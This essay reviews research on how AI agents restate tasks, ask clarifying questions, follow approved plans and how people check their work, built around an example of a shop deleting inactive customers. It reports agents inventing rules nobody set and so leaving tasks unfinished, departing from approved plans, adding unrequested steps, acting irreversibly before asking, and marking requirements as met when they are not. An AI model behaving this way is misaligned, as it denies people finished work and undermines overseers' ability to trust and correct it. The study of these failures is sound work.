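*The Missing Layer in Agentic AI Planning*, from Megagon Labs, reports that rewriting the conversation consistently worked better than using it raw. Its table doesn't support this for the basic summary, which did no better overall and much worse when the user changed course. A careless restatement can leave out the user's correction, even when that correction is the reason for restating the task.

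The guided rewrite also had trouble with vague requests, doing slightly worse on them than the basic summary. Some of these conversations contained what Mitra and colleagues call fake intent shifts, in which the user seems to make a new request but is still refining the old one. The guided rewrite could mistake the refinement for a new request. Further training on people's preferences helped. In a test on 45 conversations, people preferred the trained model's plans 49% of the time and the guided rewrite's 22%.

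These results measure how good a plan looks to an outsider. The users were fictional, so nobody could ask them what they had meant, and no agent carried out the plans. The rewrite also went to the planner without anyone confirming it. If the shop's manager saw the rewrite first, they could correct a fake shift in a few seconds.

### What the agent gains from restating

The rewrite in *RECAP* was meant to help the planner. *Rephrase and Respond* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives earlier evidence that restating a question can help the model that answers it. One of its examples is "Was Mother Teresa born on an even month?" GPT-4 sometimes took an even month to be one with an even number of days. When the researchers told GPT-4 to rephrase and expand each question before answering, its average accuracy on ten tasks rose from 65% to 90%. They also noted that the rephrased question shows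 people how the model understood the original.

Clearing up ambiguity can't explain all of the improvement, because one of the largest gains, from 21% to 87%, was on the unambiguous task of joining the last letters of four names. GPT-4 probably also benefited from writing more before it answered.

In *EchoPrompt*, Mekala, Razeghi and Singh (2023) had models repeat the question and then think step by step. In one problem, Kelly has 145 cents in coins and buys a can of pop for 55 cents. The model added up the coins but left out the purchase until it was made to repeat the question, after which it correctly answered 90. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a set of school maths problems rose from 75.1% to 82.6% with repetition, but there was no consistent gain on multiple-choice questions.

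Newer models may need this help less. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) sent each prompt twice. A language model processes text in order and can't use later words to interpret earlier ones, so a second copy lets it process the start of the question after it has processed the end. Without step-by-step reasoning, repetition clearly improved results in 47 of 70 tests and never clearly worsened them. When the models reasoned step by step, results improved in 5 tests, worsened in 1 and tied in 22.

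Leviathan and colleagues expected this, because a model's reasoning often starts by repeating the request. They mostly tested ordinary models asked to think step by step, so the result is only indirect evidence about models trained to reason. But they also observe that reasoning models often learn during training to repeat the request, so an extra repetition would add even less.

A restatement may still help an agent in a long conversation, especially if it repeats the relevant rules. Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy*, gave GPT-4o each customer request on *τ-bench* together with the customer's earlier requests, the rules that applied and a short list of suitable tools. On single attempts, this raised its overall score only from 51.4% to 52.8%, and it did slightly worse on the retail tasks. The advantage was larger when a task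 counted as solved only if the agent succeeded five times out of five. The added rules and tools may have helped more than the restated request.

With a current reasoning model, the manager's main reason to ask for a restatement is to see how the agent has understood the task. Restating the task in its private reasoning may help the agent do the work, but the manager can't correct what they don't see. For both benefits, the agent has to show the restatement, wait for the manager's answer and then write the query with the approved text in view. A general prompt to identify the goal isn't a substitute, since it changed little at the simulated bank.

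### Details that nobody asked for

Deng and colleagues' instruction to "expand" the question works well for a quiz, where there is a right answer, but in an agent's task the expansion can introduce new requirements. Suppose the shop's agent writes, "I'll email customers who haven't logged in for twelve months and then delete their records." The manager never mentioned emails, but may check only the definition of "inactive" and say yes. Thousands of people then get a puzzling message, and the log records the manager's approval.

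An agent can also mistake its own suggestions for the user's requests. In another of Mitra and colleagues' examples, a user wants an Italian restaurant, the assistant asks whether they would like pasta or pizza, and the user decides on Mexican food instead. The plan based on the raw conversation includes searches for both pizza and pasta, which only the assistant had mentioned.

Agents also invent restrictions, which are safer than an invented email but can still keep an agent from finishing its task. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) studies the summaries agents write to continue long tasks, which sometimes contain rules that nobody set. On a set of such cases, gpt-oss-120b asked for confirmation in 52 of 60 runs and completed the task in 16. After the researchers corrected the claim in the summary, the model asked in only 1 run and completed the task in 52, but it broke a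 real rule in 8 runs, up from 4.

The manager could spot such additions more easily if the agent marked whether each item came from the manager's message, the database or its own guess. The agent could mislabel an item, but the manager can check anything attributed to their message against what they wrote.

A more basic problem is that the agent may not work from the restatement. If one model writes a summary for the manager while another plans from the full conversation, the manager approves a text that the planner never receives. Even when one model does both, the original vague instruction usually stays in its context window next to the approved version. Removing the original may not be the right fix, because Mekala and colleagues found that models needed both versions to get the full benefit. It seems better to keep both and tell the agent that the approved version takes precedence.

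### Whether agents carry out the plans they state

An agent may not follow an approved plan even when it can still see the plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write a plan and then work in the usual loop of acting, looking at the result and choosing the next action. The plan stayed available, but nothing forced the agent to follow it. A program checked whether all the steps it could match had happened in the stated order, ignoring any extra actions in between.

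The table gives the range across the three models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B.

| Type of task | Runs that kept the plan | With 4–5 steps | With 6–7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using websites (WebArena) | 42–68% | 59–69% | 40–64% |
| Using websites (Mind2Web) | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% |
| Household tasks in a simulation (ALFWorld) | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% |

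The exact figures are uncertain. The researchers compared the program's verdicts with those of two people on 100 runs, using a measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The program scored 0.31 and 0.34, and the two people scored only 0.35 with each other, so judging whether an agent kept to a plan is evidently hard. Departing from a plan can also be sensible, as when an agent finds the cup in the first cupboard and has no reason to open the second. Still, the decline with longer plans appears in all four sets of tasks, and a manager would want to know about it before approving a twelve-step plan.

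An AI judge's ratings of the plans for the household tasks were also poor predictors of whether the agent would succeed, with correlations no higher than about 0.18.

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs in which coding agents fixed software. Most of the agents received a plan in their instructions, so this is a test of following someone else's plan, as an agent does when a manager has edited its proposal. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and test the fix. The study scores compliance with three fractions:

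compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned steps that the agent took. Order is the share of planned steps whose first occurrence was in the right sequence. Fidelity is the number of planned steps divided by the number of distinct steps that were planned, taken, or both, so it falls when the agent adds steps of its own.

Suppose the shop's plan is to back up, select, delete and check. The agent selects the customer records, deletes them, makes the backup afterwards, skips the check and emails the manager a report. It completed three of the four planned steps, so coverage is 0.75. Only selecting and deleting were in the right sequence, so order is 0.5. With one extra step, fidelity is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. The compliance score is still about 0.67, even though the agent deleted the records before making the backup. A manager should care less about the overall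 score than about the few steps that must happen in order.

The four models in the study departed from the plan in different ways. Devstral-small usually took all the planned steps but added others. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug on easy problems and kept closer to the plan on hard ones, which looks more like judgement than disobedience. When the researchers changed the plan to put the fix before the reproduction, Devstral-small often reproduced the bug first anyway. If a manager reorders an agent's plan, the agent may likewise revert to the sequence it learned in training.

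Oota and colleagues also tried having a program control the steps and pass them to the model according to the type of plan. One version, which broke the task into parts and assigned them in turn, raised DeepSeek's success on the household tasks from 48% to 84%. Another reached 92% by carrying out several plans and keeping the best attempt, but that approach does not work for an irreversible deletion. For the shop, a program could make the backup itself, confirm that the copy is complete and only then give the agent access to the deletion tool.

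## Questions, test cases and trial runs that separate two readings

A program can make the shop's agent back up the database before deleting anything, but it can't determine which customers the manager means. Only the manager can say, and how useful their answer is depends on what the agent asks.

A paraphrase may not show which reading the agent has chosen. If an agent told to delete inactive customers replies, "I'll delete customers who haven't used the shop for a year", that would satisfy both a manager thinking of logins and one thinking of purchases, because "used" is as vague as "inactive".

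Now suppose the agent asks whether to delete a customer who logged in last week but has bought nothing for two years. The login reading keeps this customer and the purchase reading deletes them, so no answer fits both. A separating case is a concrete example, like this one, that two readings would treat differently.

Many examples don't separate the two readings. A customer who has neither logged in nor bought anything for two years would be deleted under both, so if the manager says "yes, delete that one", the agent still doesn't know which reading is right. This is also the easiest example to think of, because the customer is so obviously inactive.

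A separating case also settles only the point on which the readings differ. Two years without a purchase is past any plausible cut-off, so asking about that customer won't reveal whether the manager means six months or twelve. To find out, the agent would have to ask about someone who last bought something nine months ago.

### What an answer is worth in bits

Information theory gives a way to compare questions before asking them. It measures uncertainty over readings as entropy:

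H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each reading, and the unit is the bit. Two equally likely readings give an entropy of 1 bit, and a single certain reading gives 0. The expected information gain of a question is the uncertainty before the answer minus the average uncertainty after it:

gain = H(before) − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer)

Suppose the login and purchase readings are equally likely. If the agent asks about the customer who logs in but doesn't buy, "keep" and "delete" are equally likely answers, and either one leaves a single reading:

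gain = 1 − (½ × 0 + ½ × 0) = 1 bit

If it asks about the customer who has done neither, the answer is certain to be "delete", and both readings survive it:

gain = 1 − (1 × 1) = 0 bits

If the manager answers carelessly and gets one answer in ten wrong, asking about the customer that separates the two readings yields only 0.53 bits of information.

The calculation becomes more useful with more readings. The manager might also want to delete only customers who have stopped both logging in and buying, or anyone who has stopped doing at least one of them. These bring the total to four readings, or 2 bits of uncertainty if all four are equally likely.

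| The shop deletes customers with | Logs in but doesn't buy | Buys but doesn't log in |
|---|---|---|
| No recent login | Keep | Delete |
| No recent purchase | Delete | Keep |
| No recent login and no recent purchase | Keep | Keep |
| Either one missing | Delete | Delete |

Each question splits the four readings in half, and each pair of answers fits only one row. The manager can therefore indicate the intended reading with two one-word replies.

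### Generate, compare, ask, discard

The full procedure has five steps:

1. The agent writes down the readings it considers possible.
2. It looks for a case on which they differ, preferably one that splits them evenly.
3. It asks the person what should happen in that case.
4. It discards every reading that contradicts the answer.
5. It repeats this until one reading is left, or until the remaining ones would have the same effect.

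At the shop, the agent can find separating cases by writing a selection query for each reading and running it without deleting anything. Suppose the login query returns 40,000 customers, the purchase query returns 46,000, and 35,000 are on both lists. The 16,000 customers on only one list are the separating cases. If the two lists were identical, the agent wouldn't need to ask which reading was meant, because the choice would make no difference to this deletion.

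The manager could also test the agent with these cases, but when the agent asks the manager about them, nobody has to rely on the agent's claim to have understood.

### TiCoder

Much of the research on this procedure concerns programming, where each possible reading can be written as a program and run. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one programmer might want 1, 2, 3, 4, while another might want every repeated number removed, leaving 1, 3, 4. A single test with this list separates the two readings.

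TiCoder, a system from 2022, asks programmers to approve such tests before it shows them any code. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe how it works. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests, and TiCoder runs every test on every program. Each test divides the programs into those that pass and those that fail, and receives a score:

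score = size of the smaller group ÷ size of the larger group

With five programs, a test that splits them two and three scores 0.67, one that splits them one and four scores 0.25, and one that all five pass or all five fail scores 0. If the programs are equally likely to be right, this score ranks the tests in the same order as expected information gain. TiCoder shows the top test to the programmer, who answers that it should pass, that it should fail, or that the case is undefined. TiCoder then discards the programs that contradict the answer. At the end, the programmer gets the remaining programs and the approved tests.

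In the original experiments, reported in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), TiCoder needed an average of 1.5 to 1.7 questions to find a test that matched the intended behaviour. But on one of the two problem sets, it found no such test within ten questions for about 13% of the examples.

Fakhoury and colleagues then tried the method with 15 programmers. Each did three short tasks, using a different assistant for each. In every task, they had to find the one correct program among up to five suggestions or say that there wasn't one. With an assistant that only displayed the suggestions, they were right 40% of the time. When they first judged two tests as pass or fail, they were right 84% of the time and found the work less demanding. When they had to supply the expected result of each test, they were right 64% of the time, which was not a statistically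 significant improvement in such a small study.

One task shows why supplying a test's result is harder than approving a proposed one. The program had to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0, and the test used the list 1, 2, 4, 6. Everyone who saw the proposed answer, 0, correctly approved it, but half of those who had to work out the answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have approved 3 if the assistant had proposed it. One wrong answer causes every correct program to be discarded, so people need a way to skip a question when they aren't sure.

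The study gave TiCoder a fairly easy task, because the researchers chose tests certain to eliminate one or two wrong programs. In ordinary use, TiCoder has to find such tests itself.

### When all the candidates agree

TiCoder can find a separating test only if its candidate programs behave differently. Similarly, several later systems sample multiple programs from one request and ask a question only if the programs' outputs differ.

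Sampling several programs and checking whether they behave differently often fails to reveal an unclear task description. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, gave three models programming tasks whose descriptions were ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, and sampled ten programs for each. On the altered versions of one set of short Python problems, all ten programs behaved identically in 50% to 73% of the tasks. One original task asked for the largest value in a list that mixed integers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the task's author wanted the largest integer.

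They also simulated the whole procedure with GPT-4.1-mini, using another model to answer its questions. GPT-4.1-mini gave a wrong solution without asking anything in 11% to 50% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. Some of these were probably ordinary programming errors, especially on the harder competition problems, but the user would get no warning either way.

More samples help, though slowly. If k samples all agree, one can be confident at level 1 − δ that the model would produce something different at most a fraction ε of the time, where:

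k = log δ ÷ log(1 − ε)

At 95% confidence, ten identical programs rule out only alternatives that the model would write more than about 26% of the time. Lowering that threshold to 1% takes about 300 samples. Richter and Papadakis estimate that taking that many samples per task would cost over $391 for 378 small tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with $13 for ten per task. Sampling cannot reveal a reading that the model never produces.

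Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, has the model write programs that disagree on purpose, rather than relying on chance disagreement. The model first lists the questions a request leaves open. For each question, it writes two throwaway programs that answer it differently, and it keeps a proposed input only if the two programs give different results. For a function that computes the volume of a sphere, one open question is what to do with a negative radius. The model would keep a radius of −2, because one program reports an error and the other returns −33.51, but it would discard a radius of 3.5, because both return the same volume.

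Running the programs matters because models often propose inputs that don't separate the two readings. For example, a function that finds the smallest number in a list might also reorder the list, or it might leave the list unchanged. A model asked to show the difference might suggest the list 3, 1, 2 and check only the returned number, which is 1 either way. Three models also wrote 600 sets of ordinary tests for Mitsui's tasks, and 42.7% of the sets contained no test that separated the two readings.

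Mitsui's method produced a usable separating case for the intended question in 34 of 40 tasks with Claude Sonnet 5 and 36 of 40 with GPT-5.5. The tasks were small, each had one deliberate gap, and Claude Sonnet 5 had also drafted them, so a real project would probably be harder.

The person's choice is then saved permanently, along with the open question and the input, in a record Mitsui calls a decision pin. Pins didn't guide later code better than a written rule with a clearly stated scope, but they can also be used to check the code. In one experiment, a newer rule silently overrode an older decision. Both models missed the conflict in all five attempts when they compared the rules as text, but running the saved input exposed it. Similarly, the shop could record that the customer who logged in last week must stay, then look that customer up after the deletion.

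### Too few questions and too many

Models rarely ask enough questions on their own. For *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted information from 419 programming problems so that each had one to three gaps, and let models ask questions before writing code. In one problem, the program must output "the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. On problems with one gap, the best model asked the necessary question 30% of the time. With two gaps, the best model asked both questions 8% of the time, and with three, hardly any model ever asked them all. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked an average of 0.29 questions per problem when it needed about 1.65, and letting it reason at length didn't help.

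The models did best on missing units and numerical precision. They did much worse when a problem didn't say what belonged to a collection, such as what makes an element "active". None of the five models compared asked the right question in more than 17% of these cases. The phrase "inactive customers" has the same kind of gap, because it doesn't say which customers count as inactive.

Telling a model to ask more often helps only if the extra questions are good. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes generating many questions and then filtering them. It drops questions that are irrelevant or that the request already answers. For each remaining question, it writes two plausible answers and three programs based on each answer, then runs all six programs on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if the majority result differs between the two answers. It then asks up to five questions,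 choosing each based on the earlier replies.

The table gives averages across four models on ClarifyCodeBench, including 80 problems with no gaps.

| Method | Share of questions that were needed | Share of needed questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides for itself | 41.6% | 19.3% |
| A second agent reviews the decision to ask (Ask-or-Assume) | 33.0% | 23.6% |
| Ask when sampled programs disagree (ClarifyGPT) | 16.6% | 28.3% |
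| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% |

ClarifyGPT asks many unnecessary questions because programs also disagree when one of them has a bug. CONTRA reduces this problem by requiring at least two of the three programs to agree. This filter evidently removes some good questions too, since GPT-5-mini asked 35% of the needed questions with it and 39% without it. Even with CONTRA, the models missed most of what they needed to ask. The scoring is somewhat harsh, since a sensible question that isn't on the benchmark's list counts as unnecessary.

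CONTRA is available as a plugin for Claude Code. Its approach would suit the shop because the agent can easily check whether two answers to a question would produce different lists of customers. If they wouldn't, the manager doesn't need to see the question.

### Deciding when to ask

A simple design is to check whether a request is clear before doing anything else. The coding assistant in *Curiosity by Design* (2025) uses one model for this check and a second to write a question if the request is unclear. Two papers from June 2026 address the same decision for agents that work in many steps.

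Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of a customer-service agent. After each tool call, it either asks the customer something or stays silent. Calculating the expected information gain over every possible goal would take far too long, so the researchers rewarded the model for how much an exchange helped it predict the customer's true goal:

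reward = average log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − average log P(goal | conversation)

The averages are over the tokens, or pieces of words, in a written description of the goal. Asking nothing scores exactly 0. In one example, a customer wanted to exchange a pair of trainers. Asking whether they still wanted the grey leather pair in size 10 scored −0.05, because they had already said so. Asking how they wanted to pay scored 0.65, because the reply included a gift card number that the agent needed.

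This doesn't make confirmation worthless, because the example covers only a "yes", and a "no" would have told the agent far more.

The simulated customers had to be strict during training. When they were more helpful, the model learned to keep asking whether there was any additional information, and the customers revealed the next part of their goal.

Across five agents, the trained model raised the average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3% and added only 0.3 steps per task. An untrained model more than four times its size asked about twice as many questions, and the success rate was slightly lower than with no questions. In a separate test, success rose as the researchers allowed more questions, then levelled off or fell. The gains are modest and most tasks still failed, but the results suggest that the choice of question matters more than the number.

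Because the model's questions come only after a tool call, they can come too late when the call does something irreversible. In one case, a customer wanted a cabin upgrade for up to $600, and the agent bought it before anyone asked whether the limit applied to the upgrade or to the whole trip.

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, separates two reasons an agent may report low confidence. The work may be hard, or the request may be vague, and only a vague request calls for a question to the user. At each step, Matsnev's prompt therefore has the agent separately rate its confidence in its next action and its uncertainty about the request. The uncertainty score runs from 0 for a fully specified goal to 1 when critical details are missing, and the agent must ask if it reaches 0.5.

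Matsnev tested this with five models on shopping and household tasks, after removing details from half of the requests. The results were scored by F1, which rises when an agent asks about the vague requests and falls when it asks about the clear ones. On the household tasks, the average F1 was 0.68 with the two numbers and 0.39 with a single confidence score, but an agent that asked about every request would have scored 0.67. On the shopping tasks, the two numbers averaged only 0.46. GLM-4.7 asked about 83% of the vague shopping requests and GPT-5.1 about 11%, so a manager would need to test the prompt on their own model before relying on it.

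Estimating uncertainty may also distract an agent from its work. Average success across all the tests fell from 28.6% with the simplest prompt to 27.0% with Matsnev's. The agents sometimes spent most of their reasoning on whether the request was clear rather than on what to do.

Neither method accounts for how much damage a wrong guess would do. Suppose the shop's agent is 95% sure of the login reading. Asking can gain at most 0.29 bits, but if the agent doesn't ask, it has a one in twenty chance of deleting thousands of the wrong customers. Asking which of two names to use for the backup file might gain a full bit, but the choice matters too little to justify interrupting anyone. An agent should therefore weight the chance of a mistake by the harm it would do, and ask before an irreversible deletion even when it is fairly confident.

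### Why Claude Code stops

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, in a sample of 500,000 real-world sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

Claude sorted the reasons for stopping into groups, of which these were the most common:

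| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Vague requests account for a fairly small share, although some of the choices between approaches were probably also choices between readings of the request. Users most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). A well-timed question might have prevented some of these interruptions.

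Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that features such as Plan Mode may affect the figures. The data also can't show how often Claude should have asked and didn't. ClarifyCodeBench measures that directly, though on artificial problems, and its results are much less encouraging.

### Previews and trial runs

Questions about single customers settle what the rule should be, but the agent may still apply it wrongly. A preview or a trial run can reveal that. A preview lists the changes the agent would make without making them, and a trial run makes them on a sample or a copy.

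A preview or a trial run can show things that neither the manager nor the agent thought to mention. A preview would show the total number of accounts to be deleted and list them, including the oldest ones, which have no login dates. A manager who expected a few hundred names and sees 40,000 will probably stop to ask why. A trial run on a copy can also reveal side effects. Some databases automatically delete a customer's orders and invoices along with the customer, and the agent's query may not mention those tables.

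A preview is reliable only if the real deletion uses the same list. If the agent writes one query for the preview and another for the deletion, the manager may approve a correct list and the agent may then delete different customers. The list can also go out of date if someone on it logs in between the manager's approval on Wednesday and the deletion on Thursday night. The agent can handle both problems by saving the approved list and deleting only customers who are on it and still match the rule.

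Small random samples often miss the difficult cases. If one in 200 of the customers due for deletion has an open dispute, a random sample of 50 has a 78% chance of containing none of them, and the agent would need about 600 customers for a 95% chance of including at least one. It is better to choose customers who appear on only one of the two lists, are close to the cut-off date, or have missing or strange values in their records.

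Some actions can't be fully tested in a trial run. An email sent to ten customers as a trial still reaches those ten people. A copy of the database may not be connected to the company that sends the shop's newsletters, so a trial on the copy wouldn't show what happens there. In such cases, the agent can show the manager the exact message and the list of recipients, but the manager has to judge the rest without a trial. These actions seem fairly rare. Claude classified only 0.8% of the tool calls in a sample from Anthropic's public API as irreversible, so extra checks for them needn't slow down most work.

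### Readings that aren't on the list

A preview may include customers with open disputes, but a question designed to separate logins from purchases will bring them up only by luck. The agent's list of readings doesn't contain "inactive, unless there is an open dispute", so it has no reason to look for a case that tests it. Bayes' rule shows why no answer can fix this by itself:

P(reading | answer) = P(answer | reading) × P(reading) ÷ P(answer)

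If the agent gives a reading a probability of zero, no answer can raise it. If that reading is the correct one, the agent could ask perfect questions, discard every other reading but one and become certain of a wrong rule.

One remedy is to include "none of these" among the readings the manager can choose from. Another is to ask about some customers on whom all the readings agree. They all agree on a customer who has neither logged in nor bought anything for two years, so the agent calculates that asking about that customer would give 0 bits of information. But if the customer is waiting for a refund and the manager says "keep", that answer contradicts every reading the agent considered, and the agent knows it has to look for another.

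The agent could therefore show the manager a few customers who appear on only one list, and a few of the 35,000 who appear on both. The ones on both lists should be unusual cases, such as customers with an unresolved support ticket, a large past order or an account that predates the login records. Some gaps will still appear only after the work starts, but looking at a handful of unusual customers would take the manager perhaps a minute and might bring up the disputes before the deletion.

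## How well people catch errors when asked to confirm

People who are asked to confirm a restatement sometimes miss errors in it, so the manager can look through a handful of unusual customers and still approve the wrong list. Trained air traffic controllers miss some wrong readbacks, and a manager who reads a restatement between two meetings may well miss more.

### How many misreadings get through

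Suppose an agent misreads 20 of every 100 tasks (the figures are invented). In 30% of those cases, the restatement hides the misreading, for instance because "dormant accounts" fits both meanings of "inactive". That makes 6 tasks on which the manager has nothing to catch. The misreading is visible in the other 14, but the manager misses 40% of these, or 5.6 on average. Altogether, 11.6 of the 100 tasks still start from a misreading:

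share still misread = misread × (hidden + visible × missed)

0.20 × (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40) = 0.116

The check has caught 8.4 misreadings, so it is worth doing. But if the manager approves every correct restatement, the agent has still misunderstood about one in eight of the approved tasks.

| What changes | Tasks per 100 that start from a misreading |
|---|---|
| Nobody checks | 20 |
| The manager checks, as above | 11.6 |
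| The restatement hides half as many misreadings | 9.8 |
| The manager misses half as many visible ones | 8.8 |
| The manager never misses a visible one | 6 |
| The agent misreads half as many tasks | 5.8 |

Even a person who checks with perfect attention would miss 6 misread tasks. To lower that number, the agent has to misread fewer tasks or restate them in a way that exposes more of its misreadings. A preview can do this, as can a case that separates the possible readings.

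The calculation also assumes that the manager never misunderstands a correct restatement and introduces an error, which could happen in practice. If it happened in more than 8.4 of the 80 tasks that the agent had understood, the check would do more harm than good.

### Plans that look right

Real people can miss much more than 40% of errors. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo for six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency or booking a flight. The assistant wrote a plan and then carried it out. Some people could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result.

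Three of the original plans were good and three were flawed. Depending on the task and the group, 75% to 97% of people judged the good plans correctly, but only 3% to 27% judged the flawed ones correctly. People who couldn't edit the plans trusted good and flawed ones about equally, with the reported figures averaging about 87% for each.

Some of that trust was more reasonable than it sounds. Experts rated the plan for paying a credit card bill as flawed, but the assistant completed the task correctly 78% of the time when nobody intervened. People more clearly missed an error in the currency task. The plan put the two exchanges the person wanted into one step, but the assistant could perform only one action per step. It never completed the task unless someone edited the plan. A tutorial had explained the format, yet at most 20% of the people who couldn't edit the plan distrusted it.

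Letting people edit the plans didn't help much either. Editing raised success on the currency task from zero to 10–13%, but it made the good plans worse on average, a harm from false corrections that the invented calculation left out. One good plan set an alarm for weekday mornings and moved Thursday's to the evening. Without further supervision, the assistant succeeded at this task 95% of the time with its own plan and 75% of the time when people could edit it first.

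A correct plan didn't guarantee a correct result. For a trip to Japan, the plan was good, but the assistant usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. It succeeded 6% of the time on its own and 23% of the time when people could check each action, so most people still let the wrong itinerary through.

A designer could try to make people think harder before they approve a plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people who reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks. The researchers planted one error in each of three plans: a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps. Before giving a final judgement, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, and a second had to consider what would happen if the most important step failed or changed.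 A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

Ghosh and colleagues recommend asking about assumptions, because people who were asked about them accepted faulty work least often. But the difference was significant only in comparison with the what-if group, not with the people who clicked "Proceed". When the researchers adjusted statistically for differences between people and tasks, the odds of an accurate judgement were less than half as high with the assumptions question as with no question. Participants found the what-if question more helpful. This evidence doesn't yet justify building either question into an agent.

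The participants in these experiments were all checking tasks that researchers had given them. The shop's manager knows the customers and has a purpose in mind, so a wrong definition of "inactive" may stand out more than a badly formatted step did in the currency plan. But the manager may also check less carefully, because the participants knew that judging the plan was their job, while the manager has other work to do.

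### Checking work that the agent has finished

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examined how people judge an agent's finished work, when they can see the result and not just a plan. It reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, worked in a web browser and kept a record of its actions and screenshots.

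In the first study, people used the agent for several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common cause, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. People noticed three times, but none of them got the right answer.

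The second study compared three ways of summarising what an agent had done. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, people recognised 39% of wrong answers. With a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they recognised 65% but took longer. Each design was tested on different tasks, so the exact gap doesn't mean much, and people's explanations are more useful. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, but a reasonable process can still use a price that the agent made up.

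For the third study, the researchers added the requirements and assumptions to the full record, with links to the evidence for each. They compared this interface with the ordinary record:

| Measure | Ordinary record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

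People found errors faster and were hardly more accurate, but they were more confident when they missed an error. The study had 12 participants, so these results are uncertain. The data are compatible with no difference in speed, and the increase in confidence is barely distinguishable from chance. The increase is still worrying, and it resembles Zheng and colleagues' finding that people who had answered an assistant's questions accepted more of its faulty answers.

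The new interface also marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. The researchers wrote these marks by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported as met still got a green tick. The shop's agent could make the same mistake in a checklist. If it writes "Active customers excluded ✓" after using the wrong definition, the tick may only discourage the manager from checking.

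A better display can help people catch an error when it shows the error itself. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, asked 20 regular users of AI agents to judge finished tasks, all of which contained an error. People judged correctly in 7 of the 23 sessions where they had only the chat and the final output. In another 23 sessions, they could also open a diagram of the agent's steps and inspect each step's inputs and outputs, and they judged correctly in 15.

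How much the diagram helped depended on the error. One instruction mixed up which news articles should go to a team chat and which to a spreadsheet. Only 1 of 6 people noticed this from the chat and output, but 5 of 6 did with the diagram, where the two branches visibly led to the wrong places. In another task, the agent was supposed to add only new customer reviews to a spreadsheet, but it added all of them. Nobody noticed this without the diagram, and only 2 of 6 did with it. The diagram showed the agent reading the old reviews, and people had to realise that the agent never used them.

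How people checked made an even bigger difference. Those who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10 sessions. One of them compared this to getting a bank statement, where people assume the summary is correct without checking each entry. Those who compared different sources, such as the instruction and the spreadsheet, were right in 17 of 23 sessions. Careful people may be more likely to compare sources, so comparing them may not explain the whole difference. Because every task contained an error, the study can't show how often the same people would have rejected good work.

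The manager can use the method anyway. Comparing the restatement with the original message and a few real customer records takes little effort, and it gives the manager more chances to notice an error than reading the restatement alone.

### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

In experiments, researchers can plant errors and count how many the participants catch. Data from everyday use are harder to interpret, because nobody knows how many requests people should have rejected. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, which ask them to allow a single action such as running a command, but reject 39% of the whole plans it presents.

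Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through the prompts by reflex. It published the figure while promoting its own product, in an article announcing a mode that replaces most of these prompts with an automated check. It also acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If 97% of commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97%, the same rate as a user who paid no attention and rejected 3% at random.

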